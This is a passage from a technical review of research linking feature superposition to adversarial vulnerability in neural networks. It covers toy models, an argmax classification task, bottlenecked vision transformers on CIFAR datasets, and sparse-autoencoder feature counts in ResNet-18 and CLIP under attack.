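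Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they suggest that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total amount. The choice of attack may also matter. When they used Elhage and colleagues' attack, which targets one output at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99, so any dip would have to be small. This agrees with the calculation above, since the squared entries in an antipodal feature's row are 1 and 1, which add up to its 2 features per dimension.

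Antipodal pairs also show that superposition need not produce an attack that spreads over many features. Only the two features in a pair affect the readout of either one, so the effective number of features in the best attack on that readout is 2. An attack spreads over many features only if the target feature overlaps slightly with many others.

Gorton and Lewis drew the feature overlaps in two of their networks as graphs, where each node is a feature and thicker lines connect features that overlap more. In the ordinarily trained network, clean inputs activated a few features that interfered little with each other, while attacked inputs activated many interfering features at once. In the adversarially trained network, clean and attacked inputs looked similar, and the overlaps were about half as large on average. The drawings are consistent with the mechanism, but they show only which features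 became active, not how much each contributed to the error.

The experiment changes the data along with the superposition, since each network is tested on inputs as sparse as those it was trained on, so sparsity itself could explain the trend. Gorton and Lewis reply that sparse inputs should make an attack harder, because fewer ReLUs are active and able to pass on a change. They also found the same rising trend in the adversarially trained networks, where the amount of superposition differs at the same sparsity. Both answers are reasonable. Two kinds of attack also produced the same trend, so it probably doesn't depend on how they searched for perturbations.

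However, this network only reconstructs its input and has no classes, so the experiment cannot show whether the features an attack uses are related to the original class or to the class the attack produces.

### A classifier with too few dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues added classes with what they call the argmax task. The input consists of k blocks of numbers, one block for each class, and every number is evidence for its class. The correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m numbers and computes a score for each class from them:

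h = W_e x,  z = W_d h

The score for class c is w_c·h, where w_c is row c of W_d. Because h has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the network has to use overlapping directions. It still classified more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. Training also led it to write the evidence for each class into h along nearly the same direction it used to compute that class's score.

Unlike with photographs, the experimenter can recompute the correct label after any perturbation by adding up the blocks again. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

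Their first proposition gives the best L2 perturbation for raising the score of a target class t relative to that of the source class s. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·W_e δ = g·δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most the length of g times the length of δ. With a budget of ε, the gap can therefore grow by at most ε‖g‖, and it grows by that much only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is then

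δ = ε g / ‖g‖

The network encodes and decodes each class along nearly the same direction, so the evidence for class i changes in proportion to w_i·(w_t − w_s). This is zero for every class except the source and the target if all the directions are at right angles, but it can be nonzero for unrelated classes if the directions overlap.

### Three classes in two dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the formula with two hypothetical models. Both have three classes in two dimensions, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). They differ only in the third direction, which is (1, 1)/√2 in model A and (1, −1)/√2 in model B.

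For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference v₂ − v₁ is (−1, 1). In model A, its dot product with v₃ is (−1 + 1)/√2 = 0, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. In model B, the dot product with v₃ is (−1 − 1)/√2 = −√2, while those with v₁ and v₂ are −1 and 1, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Each class's contribution to the gap is proportional to the square of its dot product, so classes 1, 2 and 3 contribute in the ratio 1:1:2, and class 3 accounts for half of the effect.

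An attack in the opposite direction, from class 2 to class 1, shows the consequences most clearly. Suppose that in model B the evidence for the three classes is 0, 0.5 and 0, and the budget is 0.3. The best perturbation changes the evidence to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.21, so the correct label is still class 2. But the compressed vector h becomes (0.30, 0.20), which gives scores of 0.30 for class 1, 0.20 for class 2 and 0.07 for class 3. The network outputs class 1, mostly because evidence for class 3 raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2.

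In model A, the same budget changes the evidence to 0.21, 0.29 and 0. Class 2 still scores higher than class 1, by 0.29 to 0.21, but class 3, which lies midway between them, now scores 0.35, so this network also gives a wrong answer. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a targeted attack has to make the target class score higher than every other class, not only the source. In model A, the overlap produces an error even though the attacker has changed the evidence for only two classes, so superposition can also make a narrow attack succeed.

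An attacker gains from a third feature only if it overlaps with the original class and the target class by different amounts. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of −½. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the dot product of v₃ with v₂ − v₁ is −½ + ½ = 0, and the same holds for every other pair of classes. The difference between any two scores is 1.5 times the difference between the two amounts of evidence, so the network gives the correct label for every possible input even though the directions overlap.

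With more classes, the attack can spread across many more features. Stevinson and colleagues do not report an effective number of features, but their formula can be used to estimate it for their largest network, which had 90 classes and 30 dimensions. If the 90 directions are spread evenly and the source and target directions are at right angles, the other 88 classes supply two-thirds of the change in the gap. If they contribute equally, the effective number is about 16, compared with 2 when no directions overlap.

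These classes fit the definition of interfering features. Evidence for class 3 does not help to decide between class 1 and class 2, but its direction overlaps with the direction that separates their scores. It is still strong evidence for a class of its own, so the experiment has no feature that is unrelated to every class, as brickwork would be.

### Whether attacks find the predicted direction

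Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD with an L2 budget of 0.2 and compared the successful perturbations with those the formula predicts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0.00. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the class scores hardly changed the results for the two larger networks, which were 0.96 and 0.92.

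An independent replication in 2026 found a similarity of 1.00 for all three sizes. The replicators think their figures are higher because they let PGD run to the end, while the original experiment stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. They also found that even random perturbations that fooled the network leaned towards the predicted direction, with similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for the three sizes.

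The close match is weaker evidence for interference than it appears. In a linear network, g is the gradient of the gap between two scores, so a gradient attack should find it whether or not the features overlap. The replicators confirmed this with networks that had as many dimensions as classes, where the attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

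Attacks that do not use the network's gradient provide a partly separate check. With 90 classes and a budget of 0.1, the similarity to the formula was 0.97 for PGD, which does use the gradient. It was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the effects of small trial changes, and 0.55 for Square Attack, a random search guided by the network's scores. The spread over many classes is therefore not limited to gradient methods, although Square Attack matches the formula much less closely.

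### Removing the overlap

Experiments that vary the amount of overlap give better evidence that it causes the errors. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried. Any perturbation large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct label.

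They then kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table gives the robust accuracy (the percentage of inputs classified correctly under attack) at a budget of 0.2, along with the results of the replication.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
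| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because the class with the second most evidence is likely to be closer to the winner. This could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. In the original experiment, a network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1%, so how crowded the directions are evidently matters much more than the number of classes. The number of dimensions has a separate effect, since at four classes per dimension the wider network kept three times the accuracy of the narrower one.

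The replicators found a trend in the same direction as the original paper in every column, but its size differed. With three classes per dimension in two dimensions, they measured 50.4% where the original paper reports 31.0%. They attribute the greater robustness of their two-dimensional networks to longer training, 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. In five dimensions, their accuracy was lower wherever classes outnumbered dimensions, which they attribute to a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes those settings, but the replicators found that the released code did not include them. When they ran that code unchanged, they got 34.3% for three classes per dimension in two dimensions, close to the published 31.0%. The conclusion that crowding makes the network more vulnerable therefore holds across these differences in training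 and attack, although the percentages depend heavily on both.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* raises a more basic limitation, which is that no experiment can remove the overlap between features and keep everything else the same. Widening the network until every class has its own dimension tests the proposed mechanism, but it also changes the width. When features outnumber dimensions, a network of the original width cannot hold the same number of features without overlap.

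Stevinson and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of overlap by changing a single class. During training they kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, which remained in superposition. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts. This shows that attacks move a third class's evidence because of its overlap with other classes, not because PGD changes every input indiscriminately.

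### When an attack works on another network

If attacks exploit overlaps, an attack made for one network should work on a second only when the second has a similar arrangement of directions. Stevinson and colleagues' second proposition covers the exact case. Suppose that the second network's directions are those of the first after the same rotation or reflection Q, so that its encoder is QW_e and its class directions are Qw_c. Its best perturbation is then proportional to

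(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ is the identity. The two networks have identical best attacks, even though their weights look different.

To produce more and less similar arrangements, they changed which classes tended to have evidence in the same input. In the first condition, every number was active or inactive independently of the others. In the second, classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring were often active together. They trained ten networks with different random starting weights in each condition, and compared the networks' arrangements by correlating their tables of cosine similarities between class directions. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The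 share of attacks on one network that also worked on the other was 5%, 33% and 98%, respectively.

The replicators found the same order, but the sizes differed for the pairs and the ring, which they attributed to their choice of settings. They disagree with Stevinson and colleagues about how the arrangements form. Stevinson and colleagues propose that a network prevents interference between features that are often active together, and report that paired classes end up at right angles. The replicators saw this when the network had dimensions to spare, but when it had too few, the paired classes moved towards each other until they shared nearly the same direction. Either process can make separately trained networks alike, so the explanation of transfer does not depend on which is right.

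The 5% transfer rate helps to separate the two senses of "weakly related". All ten networks in that condition learned the same labelling rule from the same kind of data. If the attacks had worked by adding small amounts of real evidence for the target class, they should have fooled the other networks too, because every network had learned to use that evidence. They nearly always failed, as one would expect if they exploited accidental overlaps that differed from one network to the next. Nakkiran's attacks were also specific to one network. However, a high transfer rate does not show that an attack uses real evidence, because the attacks that transferred at a rate of 98% still depended on interference.

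### Budget and scale

Together, the controls provide strong evidence that interference between features is enough to produce diffuse attacks that cause errors. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of a smaller budget, because the argmax network is linear and so its best attack has the same spread at every budget.

In the networks with a ReLU, the ReLU comes after the sum over features, so its threshold does not change how the best attack on a single output is spread. The spread of an attack on the total error of many outputs might change as more outputs pass their thresholds, but neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues measured this.

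Their figures include more than one budget, but not in a form that answers the question. Gorton and Lewis set the budget at 10% of the average input length, so it was smaller for sparser inputs, which are shorter. If active features take values evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original design, the budget fell from about 0.58 for the densest inputs to about 0.18 for the sparsest. Superposition increased over the same range, so their effects cannot be separated. Stevinson and colleagues report the similarity between PGD and their formula at two budgets. When the budget was reduced from 0.2 to 0.1, the similarity went from 0.96 to 0.95 with 30 classes and from 0.92 to 0.97 with 90. These changes are small and in opposite directions, and the similarity measures agreement with a formula, not the number of features involved.

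It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. Small networks cannot test that, because their designers left out nearly everything else that might make a network fragile. The inputs contain no misleading textures or mislabelled pictures, and only one layer of compression separates the input from the output. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. They expect an attack to use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be interference in a network that has too few dimensions and something else in a network that has enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also leaves open how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

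A deep network could make interference easier or harder to exploit. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage can build up, because features wrongly activated in one layer can interfere with more features in the next. Their argument is theoretical, and their toy network has only one compressed layer in which to test it. But the attacker in all these experiments changes the features directly, whereas an attacker with a photograph can change only pixels. Even if thousands of features overlap with the direction that separates "panda" from "gibbon", there may be no small change to the pixels that moves most of them the right way at once.

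## Experiments on image classifiers with a narrowed last layer

Most features of a trained image classifier are unknown, but the class directions can be read from the weights of its last layer. As in the argmax task, the score for class c is w_c·h, where h is now the final list of activations, so w_c is the direction for a class such as "truck" or "horse". Stevinson and colleagues used these directions to test whether their findings from small networks also held for photographs. They made the final list of activations so short that the class directions had to overlap, then checked whether attacks followed the overlaps.

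### Forcing classes to overlap

Stevinson and colleagues mainly used a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them together through a series of layers. Their ViT had 12 layers and summarised each picture in 384 numbers. The ten CIFAR-10 class directions can easily fit into 384 dimensions without overlapping, so the researchers added a bottleneck that works like the compression in the argmax network. It reduces the 384 numbers to m, and the class scores depend only on those m numbers.

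For CIFAR-10 they set m to 2, 3, 5 or 10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, m ranged from 20 to 100, and for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200, it ranged from 40 to 200. In each case the narrowest bottleneck had one dimension for every five classes and the widest had one for each class. They also used STL-10, which has ten classes of larger photographs. Its 5,000 labelled pictures are too few to train a ViT, so they used ResNet-50, an older, widely used network. They trained each network and its bottleneck together, five times per width with different random starting weights, and attacked it with PGD, using 50 steps and five restarts.

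A two-dimensional bottleneck leaves an attacker little choice about which classes to affect. The ten class directions lie in one plane, and if they all differ, a movement in that plane can be at right angles to at most two of them, so any attack changes at least eight of the ten scores. If the directions are evenly spaced around a circle, an attack from one class to its neighbour moves the two most affected classes about three times as far as the source or the target. By the calculation used for the argmax network, the source and target would account for about 4% of the change in the gap between their scores, and the effective number of classes involved would be about seven.

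With ten dimensions, the directions can all be equally far apart. The effects of the other classes then cancel, as they did for three directions 120 degrees apart, and the effective number falls to two.

Real networks seem to learn arrangements close to these two. The average absolute cosine similarity between two class directions would be 0.61 for the evenly spaced circle and 0.11 for the equally distant directions. Stevinson and colleagues measured 0.60 and 0.12 in ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. If photographs behave like the inputs of the argmax task, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten should make attacks work through two classes instead of many.

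### Comparing the pixels with the class directions

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues described each successful attack with two lists, each containing one number per class. The latent profile measures how well the attack's change to the bottleneck's numbers, Δh, lines up with each class direction, w_c. Its entry for class c is w_c·Δh. The input-space profile measures how strongly the pixel perturbation pushes towards or away from each class.

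They then calculated the correlation between the two lists, leaving out the source and target classes, and averaged it over attacks. Every successful attack raises the target relative to the source, so including those two could produce a high correlation even if no other class was involved. The separate measurement in pixel space is also necessary because the score for class c changes by exactly w_c·Δh, so comparing the latent profile with the score changes would give a perfect match in every network.

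In one example, an attack makes a network classify a truck as a car. The perturbation also suppresses "horse" and raises "ship", although neither change is needed to switch the classification from truck to car. The formula for the best attack on the small networks predicts such side effects when class directions overlap.

The correlations fell as the bottleneck widened. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, the average on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. Squaring these values suggests that the overlaps account for roughly 79% of the variation in the input-space profile at two dimensions and 3% at ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. Stevinson and colleagues report that the structure they predicted also appeared on STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

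The ResNet-50 results largely rule out poor training at the narrow widths as the cause of the pattern. This was a concern because the highest correlation came from a ViT with a two-dimensional bottleneck that classified only 57.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 89.1% at ten dimensions. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 94.5% at two dimensions to 97.2% at ten, yet the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% at every width while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither ResNet-50's convolutions nor ViT's attention, gave similar results, with correlations falling from 0.70 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.50 to 0.19 on CIFAR-100.

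Second Look Research, an independent group, retrained 80 networks to the same design, 20 of them with adversarial training, and released them as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. With ordinary training, their accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 pictures are within four percentage points of the original ones at every width. The release includes no profile correlations or accuracies under attack, so those figures still come from only one paper.

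### Overlap without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks without an engineered bottleneck. They varied the weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks a network's weights. Stronger weight decay tends to make a network use fewer independent directions than its layers have room for, and class directions confined to fewer dimensions have to overlap, as they do in a bottleneck. The correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the weight decay increased.

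This makes the bottleneck results more relevant to ordinary classifiers, because most training uses some weight decay. But it is a weaker controlled experiment than the bottleneck, which adds one narrow step at the end. Weight decay acts on the weights of every layer, so it can change which features the network learns as well as how the class directions are arranged. The rise to 0.79 therefore fits the explanation based on overlap but doesn't show that overlap caused it.

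### Three budgets

Stevinson and colleagues repeated the measurement with perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. There is little other direct evidence on how attacks change with the budget. The table shows the average correlation between the two profiles for the ViTs.

| Dataset and bottleneck | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 dimensions | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
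| CIFAR-10, 5 dimensions | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 dimensions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 dimensions | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 30 dimensions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 dimensions | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 dimensions | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In seven of the eight rows, the correlation is higher at 2/255 than at 8/255, so the smallest attacks follow the overlaps most closely. This gives some support to the claim that smaller budgets produce more diffuse attacks, but there is no consistent trend among the networks that are not forced to overlap their classes. In the CIFAR-10 network with ten dimensions, the correlation nearly doubles as the budget grows. In the widest CIFAR-100 network, which has as much room per class, it rises slightly and then falls. The CIFAR-10 result matters because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier also has room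 for every class.

Even a consistent trend would not settle the matter, because the correlation does not measure how widely an attack spreads. It compares the relative sizes of the entries in two lists and ignores their overall scale. Suppose that an attack at 8/255 pushes on the eight classes other than "truck" and "car" in the same proportions as at 2/255, but three times as hard relative to its push on those two. The attack would be more diffuse, yet the correlation would be the same. Leaving out the source and target classes makes the correlation a fairer test of overlap, but it also removes the comparison on which the claim about budgets depends.

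Another possible explanation for the falling rows is that the formula for the best attack is exact only for a linear network. A ViT departs further from its linear approximation as the perturbation grows, so the match with the formula should weaken even if the attack involves the same classes to the same degree. The rise at ten dimensions must have another cause. If the class directions there are nearly equally far apart, the entries of the latent profile are all close to zero and small irregularities determine the correlation, which makes 0.16 and 0.30 hard to interpret.

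The range of budgets is also narrow. At 2/255, the attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks already made at least 80% of the correct answers wrong. A sweep starting at the budgets where attacks begin to succeed would better test a claim about very small budgets.

### Equal vulnerability at every width

The networks with crowded directions were not much easier to attack, as they should have been if overlap between classes caused most of the errors. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ViTs on clean pictures, on pictures with corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects, and under PGD at 2/255. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong.

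| Dimensions | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Correct answers reversed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |

Accuracy under attack varies by just over two points, while the correlation between the profiles varies from 0.89 to 0.16. Attacks succeed about as often when the overlaps between classes explain almost nothing about them as when the overlaps explain most of their pattern. Attacks reverse a slightly smaller share of answers in the most crowded network than in any other. Attacks follow the overlaps where they exist but also succeed without them, which is the most serious limit on the case for interference in these experiments.

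Stevinson and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. Accuracy on corrupted pictures falls along with clean accuracy as the bottleneck narrows, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. They take this as a sign that attacks work through a targeted geometric mechanism, and not because a narrow bottleneck limits how much the network can represent. They are right to reject that second explanation, since it predicts that wide networks would resist attacks better. But a mechanism that depends on overlap between classes makes the same prediction, so the results do not support it either. The effects of corruption and attack also differ less than the raw percentages suggest. Corruption reversed between 13% and 15% of the correct answers at every width, so neither kind of damage depended much on the bottleneck.

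An earlier experiment gave the opposite result. In the 2025 version of the paper, Stevinson and colleagues trained a smaller ViT on CIFAR-10 to 81% accuracy, froze its weights and then replaced its last layer with a bottleneck. Under an L∞ budget of 0.01, the network with a two-dimensional bottleneck kept 61.7% of its clean accuracy, and the one with ten dimensions kept 81.8%. Each set of bottlenecks used the same frozen network, so differences within a set must come from the replaced layer. Stevinson and colleagues also ran the attacks through the frozen network with its original last layer. The class scores shifted in a similar pattern, but the network no longer gave the wrong answer.

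These useful controls suggest that crowding the class directions can make a fixed network more vulnerable, but smaller margins could produce the same effect. The frozen network with a two-dimensional bottleneck was right only 54% of the time, so many of its correct answers were probably so near the decision boundary that almost any perturbation could reverse them. When the whole network trains together with its bottleneck, as in the 2026 version, the earlier layers can adapt to the bottleneck, and the disadvantage disappears.

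In the 2025 figures, the effect of width also depends on the budget. The gap between two and ten dimensions was 20 points at a budget of 0.01, but only 2 points at 0.001, where few attacks worked, and 6 points at 0.05, where nearly all did. At 2/255, the 2026 networks may have been too close to total failure for a real difference between the widths to show. Attacking them at 0.5/255 would be a simple way to check this.

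If overlap between classes is not the main source of vulnerability, interference could still arise earlier in the network, because the bottleneck controls only the last step. Before it, the ViT has twelve layers of 384 numbers, which have to represent edges, textures, parts and backgrounds as well as whatever distinguishes the classes. The number of such features may far exceed 384 at every bottleneck width. An attack could exploit overlaps among them to shift the last layer from "truck" to "car", with no visible effect on "horse" or "ship". Stevinson and colleagues also expect interference between unlabelled features in all layers of large networks.

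This possibility means the superposition account could still be correct, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, and predictive but fragile patterns in the data, would also be present in the earlier layers and leave vulnerability unchanged when the last layer widens. More crowding also does not always mean more vulnerability. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which uses SAE activations to estimate how many features a layer holds, found that adversarial training can increase that number while making the network more robust.

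### What the classes stand in for

The experiments use classes as stand-ins for features, so a "weakly related" feature can only be another class. CIFAR-10 has only eight classes besides the source and target, and, as in the argmax task, features that belong to no class, like brickwork, do not appear. An attack could change thousands of such features while seeming to involve only two classes, or change a single texture that ships and cars share while seeming to involve several.

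The overlaps may also reflect real resemblance between classes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 tend to place classes they confuse, such as "cat" and "dog", near each other, and separately trained networks end up with similar arrangements. The attack from "truck" to "car" raises "ship", another vehicle, and lowers an animal class. Raising "ship" might therefore add a little evidence for vehicles like cars, which would make it weakly predictive and not merely interfering.

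A side experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests a better setting for studying pure interference. They took a ViT pretrained on more than 14 million images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 to nearly 100% accuracy and added a bottleneck. The network's class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between training runs. If attacks on such a network still followed the overlaps between class directions, resemblance between classes would be an unlikely explanation.

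A high correlation also does not show that the other classes helped cause the error. Unlike an input to the argmax network, a photograph does not divide into separate evidence for each class. The push towards "ship" might supply half the effect of the attack, or it might be a by-product of changes that would have made the network classify the truck as a car anyway. To find out, a researcher could remove the part of the perturbation that pushes on "ship", "horse" and every other class except "truck" and "car", keep the rest at the same size, and see how often the attack still succeeds. The accuracy figures suggest that it often would, at least at ten dimensions, where attacks made 85% of the correct answers wrong while showing almost no relation to the overlaps.

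## Counts of internal features active in attacked images

An image classifier represents many features that don't correspond to any class, and the class directions in its last layer give no information about them. Researchers can roughly count these features with an SAE. They run a clean image and its attacked version through the same network, take one layer's activations from each run, and pass both through an SAE trained on that layer. They then compare the two runs' L0, which is the number of features with a strength above zero.

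Gorton and Lewis predicted that attacked images would have higher counts of active features, because they expected interference to activate more features at each layer. An attack that changes only a few features could leave the count almost unchanged.

### One step and many steps in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network has a first layer followed by four stages. For the first layer and each stage, they averaged the number of active features over 100,000 clean images, 100,000 attacked with FGSM and 100,000 attacked with PGD.

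| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Extra features, FGSM | Extra features, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 2.2 | 28.7 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.1 | 225.4 |

With this many images, chance cannot explain even the smallest of these differences. FGSM activates most of its extra features at the start of the network, and the effect fades to almost nothing by the last stage. PGD's effect starts smaller but grows at every stage, and by the last stage attacked images activate 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps makes better use of interference that builds up through the network, which fits the growth under PGD well.

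The comparison is between two optimisers rather than two budgets, so the two extra features under FGSM in stage 4 do not show what a small-budget attack would do. Gorton and Lewis do not report either attack's budget, the norm, the number of PGD steps, or how often each attack fooled the network.

The paper's most important omission is the attacks' success rates, because the two counts, 128 and 351, support opposite conclusions depending on how often FGSM succeeded. If FGSM fooled the network on most images, an attack can evidently cause errors without activating many more features in the last stage. If FGSM usually failed, the table compares failed attacks with successful ones, and the extra features accompany success.

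The table is a safer guide than the text around it. In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in their chart of these results. They still write that the increase under FGSM stays near 1.3 times through stage 3, but the table gives 1.10 times in stage 2 and 1.03 in stage 3. They also list the four stages as having 256 to 2,048 dimensions, which are the sizes for ResNet-50. The last stage of ResNet-18 has 512. With eight SAE features per dimension, the dictionary for that stage had either 4,096 features, of which PGD activated about 9%, or 16,384, of which it activated about 2%.

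### CLIP with a random-noise control

A count can also stay the same while the features change. The 128 features active under FGSM could be the original 126 and two more, or a largely different set. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues describe an exploratory experiment that can distinguish these cases. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a panda", and choosing the closest match. The version they used labels about 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any training on that task.

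They made 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked pictures, with an L∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Publicly available SAEs converted each layer's 768 numbers into 49,152 features. For each layer, they recorded how many features were active, how many were active in both versions of a picture, and how strong the active ones were on average. They first counted features as active if their strength was above 0.1, then repeated the measurements with a threshold of 0.001 to include barely active features. They also ran the same pictures with random noise added, a necessary control because some features may respond to any disturbance. Gorton and Lewis had no such control, so the ten extra features that FGSM activates in the first layer of ResNet-18 could simply be a response to noise.

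Stevinson and colleagues present the comparison as histograms, without averages, and draw no conclusion about whether attacks activate more features than noise does. They describe the work as a feasibility test. It is better designed than the ResNet-18 experiment, since every attack succeeded and the budget is known, but it does not yet provide a number to compare with 126 and 351.

The appendix does give figures for a basic check on the method. An SAE learns from ordinary pictures, so it might fail to capture an attack's effects. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of CLIP. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP then labelled correctly. The clean figure starts at 100% because they used only pictures that CLIP got right.

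| Pictures | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Attacked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Random noise | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |

At layers 2, 5 and 8, the attack still works after the reconstruction in at least 98% of cases. The reconstruction contains only the SAE's features, so the changes in those features must be enough to produce the wrong answer. The result at layer 11 is less clear, because the SAE restores the right answer for 11% of attacked pictures but also causes wrong answers for 14% of clean ones, so it misses or distorts information that CLIP needs. At every layer, the check tests all the features together, so it cannot show which of them matter.

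*Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that answers questions about pictures, using PGD to make it prefer one class over another in its answer to a fixed prompt. The researchers had hoped that a few SAE features would account for the attack, but the difference between clean and attacked activations usually involved hundreds. The features that changed most seemed random, with no obvious connection to either class. This is the closest description of a diffuse attack that anyone has reported from inside a large model, but it is brief and informal. The researchers judged the features by eye and found the attacks hard to study, because a perturbation that worked with one prompt often failed with another. Random noise might also change hundreds of features.

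### Why a count can mislead

An attack that shifts activations in only one direction can still produce a high count. Suppose an attack on ResNet-18 moved the last stage's activations a distance of 10 along the direction that separates "gibbon" from "panda". To calculate feature strengths, a typical SAE projects the activations onto one direction per feature, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. If 4,096 such directions pointed at random in 512 dimensions, their overlap with the attack's direction would typically be about 0.04. The attack would then raise about 650 of the projections by more than 0.44, activating any of those features that had been less than 0.44 below their thresholds.

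A shift of that length is not extreme. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations so that each number had a standard deviation of 1, which gives a typical list of 512 numbers a length of about 23. The directions in a trained SAE are not random, so this calculation does not explain the 225 extra features under PGD, but it means that such an increase is compatible with a change in a single class-specific direction.

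A diffuse attack can also leave the count unchanged. If an attack slightly strengthened or weakened all 126 already active features, and those small changes together caused the wrong answer, L0 would still be 126.

Some of the extra features may result from the error. Stage 4 is the last before the class scores, so the earlier stages may already have shifted the evidence towards "gibbon". Features that usually accompany gibbons, such as branches and leaves, could then become active without contributing much to the label. PGD makes this more likely because it continues to raise the loss after the label has changed, and those later steps could account for part of the gap between 128 and 351. Stopping PGD at the first step that changes the label would show how large that part is.

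Many active features also have little influence on the output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that 300 to 700 features were typically active in each patch of an ordinary picture. They set one feature at a time to a very high strength and measured how CLIP's choice among thousands of words changed. In the deeper layers, only 10% to 15% of features had a strong, specific effect. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed the researchers' threshold. The rest had little effect or one spread over hundreds of words.

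An attack through the other 85% could still succeed. Joseph and colleagues point out that some features may work only in combination with others, and the diffuse account holds that many small effects combine. Their result does show, however, that the active features are not all equal parts of the attack.

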